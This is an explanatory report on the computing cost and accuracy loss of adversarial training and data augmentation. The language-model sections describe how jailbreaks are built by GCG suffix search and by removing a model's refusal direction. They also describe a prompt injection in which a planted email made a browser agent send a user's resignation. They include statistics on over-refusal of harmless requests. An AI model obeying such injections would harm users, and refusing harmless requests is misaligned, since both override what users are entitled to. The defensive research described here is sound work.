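Even if a perfect classifier exists, training has to find it from a limited number of examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network was right on 99.84% of its training pictures but only 83.51% of the test pictures, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's gap was 50 points. Adding dropout to adversarial training, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation, raised clean accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, it raised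 clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

### How much of the loss comes from too little data

Extra training examples can make a model less accurate, even when their labels are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can happen with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results.

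Suppose the correct output always equals the first input, and the second input is irrelevant. Before training, a model gives both inputs a weight of 0. It is then trained on one correct example in which both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and the model takes the smallest pair, ½ and ½. The first weight is now closer to its correct value of 1, but the model also uses the irrelevant input. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. A second correct example, with inputs of 1 and −1, would give the correct weights and remove the error.

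Adversarial training may do something similar by adding many examples close to the original pictures and few elsewhere. If so, more data should reduce the loss, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. They also tested robust self-training, which first trains an ordinary network, uses it to label new pictures, and then trains adversarially on the old and new pictures together. With 500,000 extra pictures and a budget of 8/255, the results were:

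| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, extra pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra pictures also help ordinary training, so the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same data. In that comparison, the extra pictures reduce the accuracy lost to adversarial training from 7.9 points to 4.6, which suggests that at least two-fifths of the original loss came from a shortage of data. The pictures needed no human labels, but someone still had to find half a million suitable ones.

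Tsipras and colleagues saw nearly the opposite pattern. With few training examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, and it reduced accuracy only as the training set grew. The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a 2020 proof by Min and colleagues that, in simple models with a weak attacker, the accuracy loss first grows and then shrinks to zero as data increases. If the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer, some loss remains no matter how much data there is.

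### Choosing the balance with TRADES

Developers can also decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed TRADES for this purpose, starting from the equation

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the boundary into another class. The first term of the TRADES loss reduces natural error, and the second, weighted by β, reduces boundary error. With β at zero, TRADES is ordinary training. If β were enormous, the network could minimize the loss by giving every picture the same answer. An attacker couldn't change that answer, but the network would be useless.

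Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it with a 20-step attack at about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each added point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the first increase is worthwhile when attacks make up more than 19% of inputs, and the second only when they make up more than 47%.

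Researchers usually choose a high weight, β, anyway. Zhang and colleagues used 6 for their main CIFAR-10 result, and *SORA* (2026) still uses 6. This makes sense when researchers are competing on robust accuracy, but a company whose users are mostly honest would probably want a much lower β.

Better methods can improve clean or robust accuracy without lowering the other. On a larger network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on a mixture of unaltered pictures and attacks at several budgets. Its ResNet-18 reached 92.77% clean accuracy and 44.85% accuracy at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was nearly six points higher than that of TRADES with β = 1 on the smaller network, at about the same robustness, although differences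 in the tests may explain part of the gain. Doubling the weight on unaltered pictures improved both of the ResNet-18's scores. On a WideResNet-28-10, the same change raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points.

### When adversarial examples improve accuracy

Training on attacked pictures can even raise clean accuracy if the network processes them separately. Xie, Tan and colleagues did this with AdvProp in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using their average and spread in the current batch of pictures. Attacked pictures produce different averages from unaltered ones, so shared settings may suit neither. AdvProp gives attacked pictures their own normalisation layers during training. The finished network doesn't use these layers, as the survey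 *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains.

On EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, AdvProp raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. It gained 6.5 points on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C and 7.0 on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs. Larger networks benefited more. None of these tests measures robust accuracy, so they don't show that a network can become more accurate and resist attackers at the same time. AdvProp also needs much more computation than ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that accuracy dropped severely when training used a five-step attack and only 15 passes through the data.

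Training against some kinds of attack can raise both robust and clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues considered an attacker who can rotate a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width. Training on the most harmful of ten such changes raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Learning to ignore these changes probably helps with unaltered pictures because ordinary photographs also vary in angle and position, whereas few contain anything like the pixel patterns of an attack at 8/255.

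### Mistakes in a moving robot

Clean accuracy measures how often a model makes mistakes, but not when, and in a machine that moves, the timing can matter more. A robot that chooses a direction ten times a second makes 600 choices a minute. Sixty small mistakes spread over that minute might do no harm, but sixty in a row would send the robot the wrong way for six seconds.

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) studied how the loss of accuracy affects robots that rely on cameras. Adversarial training, which was meant to make the robots safer, introduced new patterns of error and made their real-world behaviour significantly worse. Even with the best-performing controllers, adversarial patterns could make the robot crash.

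Newer training methods helped only a little. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested them on simulated driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. The harm to ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. A developer would need a strong reason to expect attacks before choosing adversarial training for these tasks.

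### Which part of the loss looks unavoidable

Much of the loss depends on data and method. Training on extra pictures recovered over three of the 7.9 points lost at 8/255, and better training methods have further improved the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, at small perturbation budgets, robust self-training with extra pictures gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training without them, whatever the size of the labelled training set. Tsipras and colleagues used an invented task to prove that a loss can be unavoidable, but their proof can't show how large that loss is for photographs.

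Some loss of accuracy looks unavoidable when the budget is large enough to change what a picture shows. Suppose an attack can make a blurry horse look just like a blurry deer. If the network learns to call the altered picture a horse, it will also tend to call some real deer horses. More data can't fix this, because the two pictures look the same. This probably affects only a small share of CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of 8/255, and fewer at 2/255.

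The size of the unavoidable loss is still unknown, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. For the best CIFAR-10 model, the total loss is probably between 1.7 and 5.9 points, and the unavoidable part can't be larger than the total. Training an ordinary network of the same design on the same pictures would narrow the range. Bunzel lists ordinary versions of the leading robust designs as future work.

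## What does adversarial training cost for language models?

The extra computation depends mainly on how the trainer produces the attacks. Searching for harmful wording can take dozens or hundreds of times as much computation as ordinary training. Altering the model's internal signals takes roughly six to eight times as much as ordinary training, which is close to the multiple for images. Either way, developers apply adversarial training only briefly, to a model that was already expensive to build. For classifiers with up to 2.6 billion weights, the whole defence took less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model. OpenAI has since used adversarial training on a far larger scale.

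A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token across a vast body of text, then fine-tune its behaviour on much smaller sets of examples. Adversarial training is part of fine-tuning and is meant to stop two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, to divert it from the user's task.

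### Why words are expensive to attack

An attacker can change an image gradually, brightening a pixel slightly and checking the gradient before brightening it more, but can't change text this way because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large one. The attacker can therefore use the gradient to find promising replacements, but has to run the model on each of them to see which work. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because if a model knows 50,000 tokens and the attacker may add ten to a prompt, there are about 10⁴⁷ combinations.

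The standard search, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), improves the added text one token at a time. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used a version that tries 128 candidates at each step and keeps the best. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, the gradient takes 2 units and the trials take 128, so each step takes 130, compared with 2 for an attack step on an image.

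Howe and colleagues saved computation by reusing attacks. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 new examples and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn partly from the pool and partly from unaltered text. Some attacks in the pool were therefore aimed at an earlier version of the model, whereas the standard method for images uses only attacks on the current version.

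Even with this saving, the search took nearly all the computation. By the end of training, each search ran for 64 steps, so attacking 200 examples took up to about 1.66 million units (200 × 64 × 130). Training on 1,000 examples took 3,000 units, so the whole round took up to 556 times as much computation as the training alone.

The true multiple is lower, because a program can store its calculations for the unchanged part of a prompt and process only the new ending. This helps little if the attacker changes the beginning, since the program then has to process everything after it again. Attacks on the beginning took so much more compute that Howe and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

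### Attacking activations instead of words

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer transforms in turn. Activations vary continuously, as pixel values nearly do, so projected gradient descent, the usual attack on images, also works on them. Latent adversarial training leaves the words alone and changes the activations at a chosen layer to raise the loss as much as possible, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the change.

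He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the quantity to minimise as the average over the training examples of

L(f(x), y) + λ × max over H in B of L(f(x; H), y)

Here f(x; H) is the model's output when H replaces the activations at the chosen layer, B is the set of permitted activations close to the original ones, and λ is the weight on resisting attacks. The search for the maximum is the same as in the min-max objective for images, except that it takes place partway through the model. A related method, continuous adversarial training, alters the embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

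Training on altered activations helped against real attacks in experiments by He and colleagues, even though most altered activations probably match no text that anyone could type. The researchers trained three openly available models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then attacked them with GCG. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the computation per training step in trillions of FLOPs. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

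| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Attacks on words | 58%; 3,750 | 35%; 331 | 19%; 162 |
| Attacks on embeddings | 8%; 185 | 35%; 76 | 19%; 32 |
| Latent attacks | 2%; 167 | 10%; 66 | 14%; 29 |
| Low-rank latent method | 15%; 140 | 26%; 39 | 33%; 20 |

Latent training used between 1/22 and 1/5 as much computation as word attacks, and all three models resisted GCG better afterwards. The comparison may be unfair to word attacks, because He and colleagues note that more training rounds could improve their results. Judging a film review is also much simpler than holding a conversation.

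Latent training still needs several times as much computation as ordinary training. He et al. estimate that an eight-step attack takes about two-thirds of that computation. The remaining third covers training on both the original and the altered version of each example, so ordinary training, which uses only the original, would need about a sixth of the total.

Coalson and Hong (2026) give a higher multiple in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. Using figures from an earlier study, they count 11 forward and 11 backward passes per update for latent methods, compared with one of each for ordinary fine-tuning. This matches a ten-step attack followed by one update. By the count used for images, that takes about 7.7 times as much computation as an ordinary update.

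### Reducing the remaining computation

The low-rank method in the last row of the table is meant to reduce the computing resources needed for latent training in two ways. He and colleagues freeze the model's weights and train only a small module that corrects the activations near the end of the text. "Low-rank" means the module can adjust the activations in only a few directions. They also compute each attack on a copy of the model that lacks a quarter of the neurons in certain blocks, then apply the attack to the full model.

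Together, these changes reduce computation per step by 29.6% on average, but they raise the attack success rate by 13 points on the Llama model, 16 on Qwen and 19 on Pythia. The saving is smallest on Llama, the largest model, at 16%, compared with 31% on Pythia and 41% on Qwen. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but developers of very large models may save less than 30%.

For Pythia, training only the small module raised the attack success rate from 14% to 26%, and using the reduced copy raised it to 33%. Removing half of the neurons instead of a quarter raised it to 89%. Attacks computed on a copy this damaged hardly worked on the full model, so training against them helped little.

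The method may be more valuable for its memory savings. It cut peak memory by 57% to 74%, because the trainer no longer had to store gradients and other working data for every weight. A team might need only one processor where full latent training needed two or more.

Coalson and Hong avoid searching for a separate attack on each example. Earlier researchers had found that removing a single direction from a model's activations can often stop it from refusing harmful requests. Many jailbreaks work partly by weakening the signal in that direction. Coalson and Hong find the direction, remove it during training and teach the model to refuse without it. They then find the direction the model now relies on, remove both, and continue this way for ten rounds. They want a model that "fails closed", meaning it still refuses after an attack has disabled part of its refusal mechanism.

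Removing the directions takes almost no computation, so each update needs only about two forward and two backward passes. The table below averages the results for five chat models with 2 to 14 billion weights, tested against six kinds of jailbreak. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the models answered.

| Training | Forward and backward passes per update | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
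|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 28.4% | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 1 of each | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| Removing one direction | 1 of each | 3.3% | 59.6% |
| Attacks on embeddings | 11 of each | 4.5% | 46.4% |
| Latent attacks | 11 of each | 2.1% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed training | about 2 of each | 1.6% | 79.6% |

Fail-closed training roughly matched the robustness of latent training with less than a fifth of the passes, and the gap in attack success between them could be due to chance. But fail-closed training was weaker against some attacks. On one model, a jailbreak that never succeeded after latent training succeeded 21.5% of the time after fail-closed training. Another fail-closed model complied with more than 83% of harmful requests when the attacker supplied the opening words of its answer.

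### The price in refused requests

A robust image classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. In a robust chat model, the equivalent loss is often over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. For example, the model might refuse to tell a user how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill".

Most of the damage seems to occur with requests of this kind. After latent training, Coalson and Hong's models answered 61% of them, down from 92%, but still answered 94% of everyday instructions, down from 98%. Their average conversation quality score fell from 6.6 to 5.9 out of ten, while fail-closed training lowered it only to 6.3.

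The comparison probably makes fail-closed training look better than it is. Coalson and Hong trained their models on 200 harmless requests from the same collection as the 50 test requests. For the other methods, they used published models or the original researchers' recipes. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the training examples, which other teams could easily add.

Developers can also choose how much weight to give ordinary behaviour, much as they can with β in TRADES. Coalson and Hong raised this weight from 0 to 2 on a 2-billion-parameter model. Compliance with harmless requests rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, while the success rate of four strong attacks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. This trade-off is far better than the one on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

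One likely reason is that most everyday requests look nothing like harmful ones, so a model can learn to treat the two differently. This is harder near the boundary, where even people disagree about what a model should refuse. On tasks with clearer answers, adversarial training may not reduce performance at all. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, where most tasks had definite labels, accuracy on unaltered text usually held steady or improved during adversarial training.

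### Attackers gain more when both sides double

Howe and colleagues asked whether attackers or defenders benefit more from additional computation. They tested two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion weights. Six tasks required a choice between two answers: recognising spam, judging film reviews, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the less harmful of two, comparing passwords and comparing the lengths of two words. In a seventh, chat models had to refuse harmful requests.

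All three attacks added meaningless text, usually at the end of the prompt. One tried random tokens, one was GCG, and the third, BEAST, built the text one token at a time. An attack counted as successful only if the model had handled the original prompt correctly.

Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. The GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. In spam detection, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

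Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total.

The team then measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. For every model size tested, the attacker's computation grew more slowly than the defender's. If, for illustration, it grew with the square root of the defender's, an attacker would need only 1.41 times as much computation to keep the 2% success rate after the defender doubled its own. An attacker who also doubled its computation would succeed more often.

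This result concerns growth, and an attacker can still need a lot of computation for each attempt. The defender trains once, but GCG, as Howe and colleagues used it, starts a new search for every message. On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining computation lowered one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attack used 0.0001% of the pretraining computation per email, so attacking ten emails took as much computation as the defence. This ratio is approximate because the team corrected some of its FLOP counts by hand after finding a programming error. The attacker would need far less computation per email if the same added text worked on many emails.

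Howe and colleagues point out that training with latent attacks is more efficient than training with GCG, and might shift the balance towards the defender. It would certainly reduce the defender's computation at the start. But if latent training needs a tenth of the computation at every level of robustness, the computation an attacker needs still grows just as slowly each time the defender doubles theirs. To reverse the attacker's advantage, a new method would have to make each doubling increase the attacker's computation by more.

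A small change in the attack can also undo much of the defence. Howe and colleagues trained models against attacks that add text at the end of the prompt, then tested them with the text in other places. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the text came 90% of the way through the prompt, but no model reliably withstood it at the beginning. Defending more positions requires training on them, which takes more computation.

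### Larger models need more computation but a smaller share

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed Howe and colleagues' public data to find out how the cost of a fixed level of robustness grows with model size. The paper is a single-author preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, though Canale registered the method and decision rules before examining the results. The main analysis covers eight Pythia models trained to recognise spam, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. The target for each model was to reduce the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack to 10% while keeping accuracy on unaltered emails within two points of its starting value.

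The computation needed to reach this target, including the search for attacks, followed

defence computation = a × N^0.60

where N is the number of weights and a is a constant. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. At 0.60, a model with ten times as many weights needs about four times as much computation to defend.

This is compatible with the finding that larger models are less efficient to defend, because it measures the defence relative to pretraining. The largest model in the analysis has about 340 times as many weights as the smallest. By Canale's formula, defending it takes about 33 times as much computation, which agrees with Howe and colleagues. But all the Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so pretraining computation rises about 340-fold. The defence therefore falls from about 0.3% of pretraining computation to 0.03%. A developer who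 can afford to pretrain the larger model should find its defence easier to afford.

The formula may also help explain why the attacker's advantage narrowed on larger models in the original study. Each GCG step runs the target model, so a 128-step attack takes roughly 340 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest. The defender's computation rises only 33-fold. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues, but none of their models reached that point.

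The exponent could be misleading, because the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, and the attacks grew stronger more slowly for the smaller models. This probably overstated the compute needed to defend the small models, and so understated how fast that compute grows with model size. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide a range to show whether the growth was understated. Weak evidence also suggests that the compute needed rises faster among larger models. Applying the formula to a model with hundreds of billions of weights would therefore be little better than guessing.

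On three other tasks, Canale estimated exponents of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, although the last was too uncertain to classify. Random tokens take much less computation to generate, but training against them never reached the target robustness. GCG still succeeded at least 15% of the time against every model trained this way.

### Atlas and GPT-Red

People attacking a commercial product may do more than add a few tokens to the end of a prompt. OpenAI therefore trains language models to find new attacks, then uses those attacks to train its products. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this process for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user.

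Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model by rewarding it when an attack works. The model writes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the Atlas agent's predicted reasoning and actions. The attacking model can then revise the instruction several times before finalizing it. In one attack found this way, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

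Each trial can take far more computation than a trial in GCG. The attacker can test a candidate suffix on a classifier by running the model once, but testing an instruction aimed at a browser agent may require simulating a task with tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks that worked and released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025, but it didn't publish the computation used or the change in attack success. It also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so it will probably keep searching for attacks and retraining the agent for as long as it offers Atlas.

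OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), announced in July 2026, describes a much larger effort. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacking model it keeps for internal use, against a varied group of defending models, which were rewarded for resisting its attacks and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. Its training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, though the announcement gives no figure in FLOPs.

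OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company's main claims for the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, are:

- It failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection as the company's best model from four months earlier.
- It failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.
- One type of attack, which had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, now succeeded less than 10% of the time.
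- It lost none of its normal capabilities and didn't become more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

All these results come from OpenAI's own tests. The 0.05% figure is the weakest evidence of general robustness, because GPT-Red also supplied the attacks used in training. Image models given single-step adversarial training could resist the attack they trained on and still fail against others. The same failure is less likely here, because GPT-Red's attacks are much more varied and OpenAI tested with situations held back from training. People using different methods may still succeed more often than GPT-Red.

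A less reassuring result from the same announcement is that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, an attacker would need 18 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.05%, it would take almost 1,400. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows how much the model's apparent safety depends on which test a reader chooses.

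The claim that the model lost no capability is plausible for prompt injection. When a web page contains an instruction to send away the user's files, the right response is usually clear, and learning to ignore the instruction shouldn't make the agent worse at its task. Training against jailbreaks is more likely to involve a trade-off, because some harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. OpenAI says it tested for excessive refusal, but its announcement doesn't give the scores, so readers can't tell how large a loss the tests would have detected.

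The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), suggests that robustness improves when developers expand the attacker's search, the computation for joint training, and the range of training situations together. Expanding the range takes engineering work as well as computation, since each situation needs its own threat model. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations, and attacks that use images or other media. OpenAI plans to extend its training to these.

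A finished attacker can help train more than one model, which spreads out some of the expense. OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each production model since GPT-5.3. But once a new model resists nearly all of an attacker's attacks, training on them improves that model very little, and OpenAI has to train a stronger attacker.

Testing adds another large expense. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older processor. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million. OpenAI also said it would keep running automated attacks for as long as the model was in use.

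## Is data augmentation the cheap option?

Data augmentation is usually a low-overhead way to cope with random corruption. Flipping and cropping pictures takes almost no computation and tends to raise clean accuracy, and no form of augmentation adds computation at prediction time. More elaborate kinds can multiply training computation by two to six, and one early search for the best alterations took 15,000 processor-hours. No kind of augmentation gives much protection against an attacker.

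### Flips, crops and blends

Simple augmentation makes a small random change to each picture as the program loads it. The program might mirror the picture half the time, or crop it to a random part and enlarge that part to full size. Over 90 passes through the training set, the network trains on up to 90 versions of each photograph, all with the same label. Each pass still contains the same number of pictures, so the network needs no extra computation.

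The engineer has to know which changes leave the label correct. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) point out in *AutoAugment* that mirroring images helps on CIFAR-10 but not on handwritten digits, since a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2.

Mixup changes the label along with the picture. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, take two random training examples and train on a blend of them:

new picture = λ × xᵢ + (1 − λ) × xⱼ

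new label = λ × yᵢ + (1 − λ) × yⱼ

The program draws λ at random between 0 and 1 for each blend. If λ is 0.7, it blends a cat image and a dog image into a picture that is 70% cat, and the network should assign 70% probability to "cat" and 30% to "dog". This takes a few lines of code and almost no computation.

Data augmentation can require longer training before it helps much. On ImageNet, Mixup lowered the error of a ResNet-50 only from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 passes through the data. After 200 passes, the error was 22.1% with Mixup and 23.6% without it. For the imaginary classifier, whose ordinary run of 90 passes takes one training unit, 200 passes with Mixup would take about 2.2 units. Small networks may not benefit at all. On short spoken commands, Mixup cut the error of a larger network from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of a small one from 10.3% to 11.3%.

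Mixup can also worsen calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) measured the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on four CIFAR-10 networks. On unaltered pictures, the gap averaged 5.7% after ordinary training and 13.9% after Mixup. On corrupted pictures, where ordinary networks are badly overconfident, Mixup reduced the average gap from 23.0% to 11.4%.

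*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example of how Mixup can pull a model away from the right probabilities. There are two possible inputs, and the positive label is correct 25% of the time for one and 75% for the other. Ordinary training of a logistic model recovers both percentages exactly. Mixup also trains the model on every blend of the two inputs. The blended labels lie on a straight line, but a logistic model's predictions follow a curve, so the model can't fit them all exactly. If the inputs are equally common, the best fit for the second input is about 74.8% instead of 75%. This error is tiny, but the effect on deep networks seems to be much larger.

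### Searching for the best alterations

AutoAugment replaces the engineer's judgement with a search. Its policies have five parts, one of which the program picks at random for each picture. A part consists of two alterations, each with its own probability and strength. One part might shear the picture with probability 0.9 and then invert its colours with probability 0.8. With 16 alterations, 10 strengths and 11 probabilities to choose from, there are

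(16 × 10 × 11)¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 × 10³² policies.

A controlling network generates an augmentation policy, and a small image network trains with it. The small network's accuracy on held-out pictures is the controller's reward. The search tested about 15,000 policies for each data set. For CIFAR-10, the trials used only 4,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, but the search still took 5,000 hours on Nvidia P100 processors, or about 20 minutes per policy. The ImageNet search took 15,000 hours.

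The resulting policy lowered the best published error on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% to 1.5%. Others could reuse the policies without running a search themselves. For example, the policy found on ImageNet cut the error on a dataset of aircraft photographs by 1.8 percentage points.

Searching for an augmentation policy soon became much cheaper. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) estimates that, at $1.50 per processor-hour, finding one CIFAR-10 policy costs about $7,500 with AutoAugment and $7.50 with its own method. In the comparison in *FreeAugment* (2024), later methods take 0.1 to 5 hours, though on different processors. Searches in other fields can still require a lot of computation. For speech recognition, *G-Augment* (2022) ran 2,000 trials of about ten hours each on eight Google processors, for a total of about 160,000 processor-hours.

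*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) nearly eliminates the search. It picks alterations at random from a list of 14, and the engineer sets only how many to apply to each picture and how strongly. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 77.6% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as with AutoAugment and 1.3 points above the baseline.

The same team found a flaw in searching with small networks. Larger networks and larger training sets both needed stronger alterations, so a policy tuned on a small network and 4,000 pictures may be too weak for the full-size network and dataset. RandAugment can be tuned directly on those, but each setting then needs a full training run, which is probably why *FreeAugment* lists it at 33 hours, more than the faster searches. An engineer who tries five settings on the imaginary classifier uses 5 training units to get one model.

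### AugMix in the one-unit example

AugMix aims at corrupted pictures in particular. For each training picture, it does the following:

1. Build three chains of one to three random alterations and apply each chain to the original.
2. Blend the three results with random weights.
3. Blend the outcome with the original, so that it doesn't stray too far.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second version.
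5. Run the original and both versions through the network and train on all three predictions.

The loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ × JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

Here p₀ is the prediction on the original, p₁ and p₂ are the predictions on the altered versions, and λ is now a fixed weight. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of the three predictions from their mean. It is zero when they agree, so this "consistency" term penalises a network whose predictions change when the picture changes slightly.

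Hendrycks and colleagues describe the added computation as limited. That is fair for the blending, but the loss adds much more because it requires processing three pictures. A forward and backward pass takes 3 units of computation per picture, so the total is 9, and the imaginary classifier's training rises from 1 training unit to 3. The team also trained its ImageNet network for 180 passes over the data. At that length, the classifier needs 6 training units, not far below the 7.7 for training against a ten-step attack over 90 passes.

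The compute needed for each prediction stays the same. At 346 million queries, training and serving together take 7 training units instead of 2. At a hundred times as many queries, they take 106 instead of 101, an increase of 5%.

AugMix lowered the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 29.0% to 12.5% across four networks. Adversarial training lowered it only to 27.2%, and its error on unaltered pictures was 17.3%, compared with 5.1% for AugMix. On ImageNet, AugMix reduced the error on unaltered pictures from 23.9% to 22.4%. AugMix's longer training probably doesn't explain this improvement, because extra passes through the data didn't improve an ordinary ResNet-50 in the Mixup experiments.

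Blending without the consistency term provides most of the full method's benefit with a third of the computation. On one CIFAR-10 network, ordinary training left an error of 26.9% on corrupted pictures. Blending alone, which trains on one picture at a time, reduced it to 13.1%, and the full method reduced it to 11.2%. Blending alone therefore achieved 88% of the improvement.

### Accelerators that wait for pictures

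FLOP counts miss another expense. The network runs on an accelerator, such as a GPU, while ordinary processors usually load and alter the pictures. If they fall behind, the accelerator sits idle, and the team pays for it anyway. *GuidedMixup* (2023) therefore measures overhead in time:

overhead = (time with augmentation − time without) / time without × 100%

It switches off parallel image processing to make the comparison fair, so its figures are better for ranking methods than for setting a budget.

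Suppose an accelerator can train on 1,000 pictures a second and the ordinary processors can make 3,000 alterations a second. RandAugment with two alterations per picture causes no delay, because the processors can prepare 1,500 pictures a second. AugMix trains on each original and two altered versions of it, and each altered version needs about six alterations. At twelve alterations per original, the processors can prepare only 250 originals a second. The accelerator could handle 333, so it is idle a quarter of the time.

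Dropping the consistency term leaves the accelerator idle for a larger share of training. The processors prepare 500 pictures a second, but the accelerator could take 1,000. The network does a third of the work it does with full AugMix, but training time falls only by half.

Such delays affect research. In *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025), an AugMix experiment on four Nvidia A100s ran for only six passes because transforming the pictures took so much computation. The experiment also needed smaller batches because each picture came in three versions.

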